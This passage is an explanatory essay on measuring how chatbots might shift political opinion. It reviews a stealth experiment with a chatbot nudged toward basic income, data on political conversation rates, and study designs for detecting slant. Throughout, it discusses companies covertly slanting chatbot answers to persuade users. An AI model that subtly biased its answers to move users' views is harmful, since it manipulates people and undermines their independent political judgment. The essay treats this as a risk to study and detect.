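Velez and colleagues discuss several limits that could bias the result in either direction. They picked an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants to keep talking, and steered them towards economics. A company trying the same thing on abortion would probably achieve less. But their instruction was deliberately mild. A determined company could train a model to persuade or feed it biased sources, and its users might have trusted it for years, not weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The sample was unusual too. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and 51% of participants in the experiment were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states.

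Even with this mild treatment, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified version did, by 0.12 to 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have much effect, and that users or auditors would then be more likely to notice. This argument applies less well to a slant in answers to users' own questions, because such a slant is harder to spot than Grok's off-topic remarks about South Africa.

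The chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held, so the 0.034 SD figure also doesn't estimate a change in public opinion. It pushed 855 supporters of basic income one way and 468 opponents the other, with people who had been neutral split between the two. The separate estimates for supporters (0.022 SD) and opponents (0.057 SD) imply that the stealth group's average support moved by less than 0.01 SD. A company with an agenda would presumably argue the same side with everyone, so the individual shifts would add up.

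The experiment covered one policy, so it can't show what happens when a model leans the same way on dozens of issues. Each answer might have very little effect, but users would encounter the slant far more often, and it might affect their general outlook or their choice of party. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to detect it. Audits have detected political leanings in many chatbots, but people have kept using those chatbots.

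The main experiment also didn't test advice that people seek. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to help stop one candidate. She asked Claude, which advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. This answer was probably more likely to influence her than a passing remark about basic income would be, because she was undecided, had a ballot to fill in and had asked for help.

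### How often people bring up politics

Conversations like hers are rare, but how rare depends on what researchers count. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. Zu counted a conversation as political if any of the user's messages concerned government or public power, which includes asking about a benefit or drafting a complaint to an agency. By this broad definition, 3.9% were political.

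The share of conversations that were political ranged from 3.3% in a collection of ordinary ChatGPT use to 18.7% among conversations that people had chosen to share publicly. None of the collections is a representative sample of users, and Zu warns against treating the percentages as population estimates. Longer conversations were more often political. In the ChatGPT collection, the share rose from 2.6% when the user sent a single message to 12.4% when they sent more than ten.

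About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or argued a point. Users who ask for information or an explanation rely on the chatbot to select and order the facts, so emphasis framing has more opportunity to influence them than in a debate where they have already taken a side.

More recent figures come from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy, uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. The table compares these figures with Zu's estimate.

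| Source | Period | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu | 2023–25 | Any message about government or public power | 3.9% |
| Free Systems | April–May 2026 | Politics or public records as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
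| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | Touches on politics | about 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | About elections or voting | over 5% |

The first two figures for 2026 differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because one counts only cases where politics is the main topic and the other counts anything that touches on politics. The share about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day, so a yearly average would hide the days when a slant could most affect a vote. The estimate for voting advice rests on only about 25 conversations. Anthropic reports that people asked for help deciding how to vote much more often in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in those contests have few other sources, so they would have less to check a slanted answer against.

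Claude's users are also a small part of the public. In three surveys in March and April 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini may talk about politics more or less often than Claude's users do.

### From conversations to people

A share of conversations is not a share of people. If 5.75% of conversations touch on politics, far more than 5.75% of users may have had one. Suppose each of a person's conversations has the same, independent chance *p* of touching on politics. The chance of at least one political conversation in *n* is

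1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0575 and *n* = 40, this is 1 − 0.9425^40, or about 91%.

In reality, some people talk to a chatbot about politics often and others never do. If a quarter of users had all the political conversations, 23% of their conversations would be political. Nearly everyone in that quarter would have at least one political conversation in 40, so reach would be 25%. The table shows the same calculation for other topics. The immigration figure comes from Velez and colleagues' service, and the others come from Anthropic.

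| Topic | Share of conversations | Reach if evenly spread | Reach if a quarter of users have them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 91% | 25% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 18% | 14% |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 11% | 10% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Clustering makes the most difference for common topics. When a topic is rare, few people meet it twice anyway.

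The basic income experiment shows how much clustering can reduce the number of people exposed. The stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them. If the mentions had been spread evenly and independently across conversations, about 89% of people would have seen at least one, but only 60% did.

Reach is also specific to an issue. Someone who meets politics in one of 40 conversations may have asked about a tax form, which gives a chatbot no chance to frame immigration. For a single issue, a rough estimate of the average shift across all adults is

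share who use chatbots × share of users reached × effect on those reached

According to Free Systems, surveys suggest that half of American adults use AI chatbots. Suppose that 11% of these users discuss immigration within 40 conversations, and that every chatbot's default answer moves them in the same direction by 0.14 SD, as GPT-4o's history summaries did. The average shift across all adults is then 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.14, or about 0.008 SD, which would change the result of an evenly divided vote by roughly 0.3 percentage points. After 400 conversations, 70% of users would have discussed immigration, and the average shift would be about 0.05 SD, or 2 points, if none of the effect faded in the meantime.

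These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the history summaries may not have been slanted at all and people have firmer views on immigration than on a strike in 1919. The calculation also leaves out AI-written posts, search summaries and feeds, which reach people who never open a chatbot. It still shows that a slant too weak for anyone to notice in a month could matter over a year, depending largely on how quickly the effects fade.

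### Why experimental results may not carry over

Better figures for reach would still not be enough to estimate the effect on a population, because people may respond to a message differently in an experiment than in ordinary life. Most experiments have captive audiences, which tends to make effects look larger.

Letting people choose what they read can make a frame more powerful. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran a framing experiment on health care policy over time and let some participants choose what to read. In earlier experiments, the effects of frames had usually faded. Here, people who chose their own information kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later ones. The effect was as strong as when the researchers repeated the early frame several times. If chatbot users behave the same way, the first answer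 they get about an unfamiliar ballot measure could matter more than experiments that assign people's reading would suggest, especially if their later questions assume the first answer was right.

Experiments can also miss effects that occurred before they began. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, point out that almost all such studies ignore what participants had already encountered. Suppose a frame lowers support for a policy by 5 points the first time someone meets it and does nothing after that. If 80% of participants have already met it, only the other 20% can respond, and the experiment finds an effect of 1 point. A reader might conclude that the frame hardly matters, although it has already lowered public support by 4 points. The experiment on X had a similar problem, since switching off the ranked feed did not undo whatever effects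 years of use had already had. Chatbots have been widely used since the end of 2022, so experiments on their regular users could miss earlier effects too.

Competition between frames works in the other direction, since a voter who asks a chatbot about immigration will also hear about it from many other sources. Velez and colleagues' participants kept following the news as usual, but politicians had paid little attention to the study's topic, basic income. If a popular chatbot began to move opinion on a major issue, the losing side would also respond with advertising, complaints or a rival chatbot. An experiment with a few thousand participants is too small to provoke that response.

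How far repeated exposure builds up depends on how quickly each effect fades. If regular use adds the same amount every week and a fixed share of the total fades every week, the effect levels off at

weekly addition ÷ share that fades each week

In the social media pilot, about 16% of the effect faded each week for the first three weeks. If ordinary chatbot use added 0.01 SD a week and effects faded at that rate, the total would level off at about 0.06 SD. If only 2% faded each week, the total would approach 0.5 SD, but this would take years. No experiment has lasted long enough to tell these possibilities apart. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no build-up, but for the first five weeks most of the stealth group had not seen any mentions.

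Spillovers, in which one person's exposure affects someone else, can distort the comparison between chatbot users and a control group. Suppose a slanted chatbot moves its users by 4 points, and what they tell others moves the control group by 1. The measured difference is then 3 points, which understates the effect on users and leaves out the effect on everyone else. Spillovers between participants were probably negligible in Velez and colleagues' study because the few thousand participants were scattered among tens of millions of voters. For the same reason, the study could not show whether a slant spreads.

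Researchers have no unexposed population to compare with chatbot users. Adults who don't use chatbots are likely to differ from those who do in age, education and interest in politics, and they still read posts that chatbots helped to write. Comparing public opinion before and after chatbots arrived doesn't isolate their effect either, because wars, elections and price rises happened over the same years.

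### Staggered rollouts

When a company introduces a system in some places earlier than in others, researchers can use the later places as an unexposed comparison group until the system arrives there. Suppose AI-written answers appear in half the states in January and in the rest in July. By June, support for a policy has risen from 40% to 44% in the early states and from 42% to 44% in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between those gains, or 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful if the company started with the states where people were most enthusiastic about AI.

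Free Systems used the same method to study chatbot use around the May 2026 primary elections. In eight states that voted that month, politics rose as a share of Claude conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, compared with 22 states that voted later. Only two of 210 topics grew more than politics in the May states, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't show whether Claude's answers affect people's beliefs, because it measured only how elections affect what people ask.

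To study beliefs, researchers would need to survey opinion in each state before and after a change to the chatbot. Small effects would be hard to detect because a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.03 SD, as large as the stealth effect. Combining many states would reduce that error, but it would not remove the influence of local events that coincided with the rollout.

### Outages and bans

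A sudden outage also creates a comparison group, since users of one chatbot lose it while users of others don't. Nobody can prepare for it, so people select themselves into the affected group only through their original choice of chatbot. But most outages are short, and people don't lose the opinions a chatbot suggested when it goes offline for an afternoon. They may also switch to another chatbot. Outages are better suited to studying outcomes that depend on that day, such as whether people find their polling place or how they vote on an obscure ballot measure.

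A national ban lasts longer, but governments usually have political reasons for imposing one, and whatever prompted the ban could itself change opinion. Some users would also get around the ban, and they would probably be the most interested in politics.

Zu compared American users' chatbot messages just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024, using users in other countries as a comparison group. After the announcement, Americans did not bring up politics much more often, but those who did were more likely to express an opinion, and their opinions were more emotional and more extreme. No similar change occurred in other countries. As in the Free Systems analysis, the influence runs from politics to the conversation. Logs alone can't track beliefs, since only 8.2% of political conversations in the ChatGPT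 collection contained any explicit statement of the user's own position.

### Randomizing whole communities

If researchers assigned whole towns to different versions of a chatbot, most friends and neighbours would be in the same group, so the difference between towns would include the effect of what people pass on to each other. If researchers gave the altered version to everyone in some towns and to half the users in others, they could also measure how much beliefs changed among the users who didn't receive it.

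The cost is a much larger sample. Two equal groups of individuals would need about 27,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. People in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra resident adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each town and *ρ* is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and *ρ* = 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the study would need some 81,000 people in 810 towns. Surveying the same people beforehand would help a great deal. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each person's view, which cut their margin of error roughly in half. A similar gain here would reduce the requirement to about 20,000 people in 200 towns.

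Only the company that runs a chatbot could make such a change for a whole town, and giving residents a deliberately slanted chatbot without their consent would be hard to defend. A milder experiment could compare two answers the company already considers fair that order the arguments differently, or test a change meant to reduce an existing slant. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources likewise only reduced exposure to them.

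### Long panels linked to usage logs

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly. If participants consented to having their answers linked to records of their conversations, researchers could see which frames each person encountered, how often, and what they believed before and after. Velez and colleagues ran an experiment with this kind of panel for about three months, on a service they operated themselves.

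In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review other long-term studies of chatbot users, including randomized trials lasting three to twelve weeks, mostly about loneliness, companionship and dependence. They warn that people drop out of long trials, that those who agree to take part are unusual, and that participants may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are keeping their conversations.

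A panel without random assignment would be easier to run for years but harder to interpret. If its members asked more questions about crime and then favoured tougher sentencing more, the answers may have persuaded them, or they may have asked because their views were already changing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by randomly varying something small for each member, such as the default model or the order of arguments in its answers, and tracking the effect in the logs and surveys.

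Lack of access to chat logs has been the main practical barrier, and companies have begun to lower it. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside groups, including a University of Oxford lab and the AI evaluator METR, write questions that Claude answers about each conversation in a sample. A researcher could use this to estimate how often Claude's answers on immigration begin by discussing crime. To find out whether those answers changed anyone's mind, the researcher would also need to survey the people who received them.
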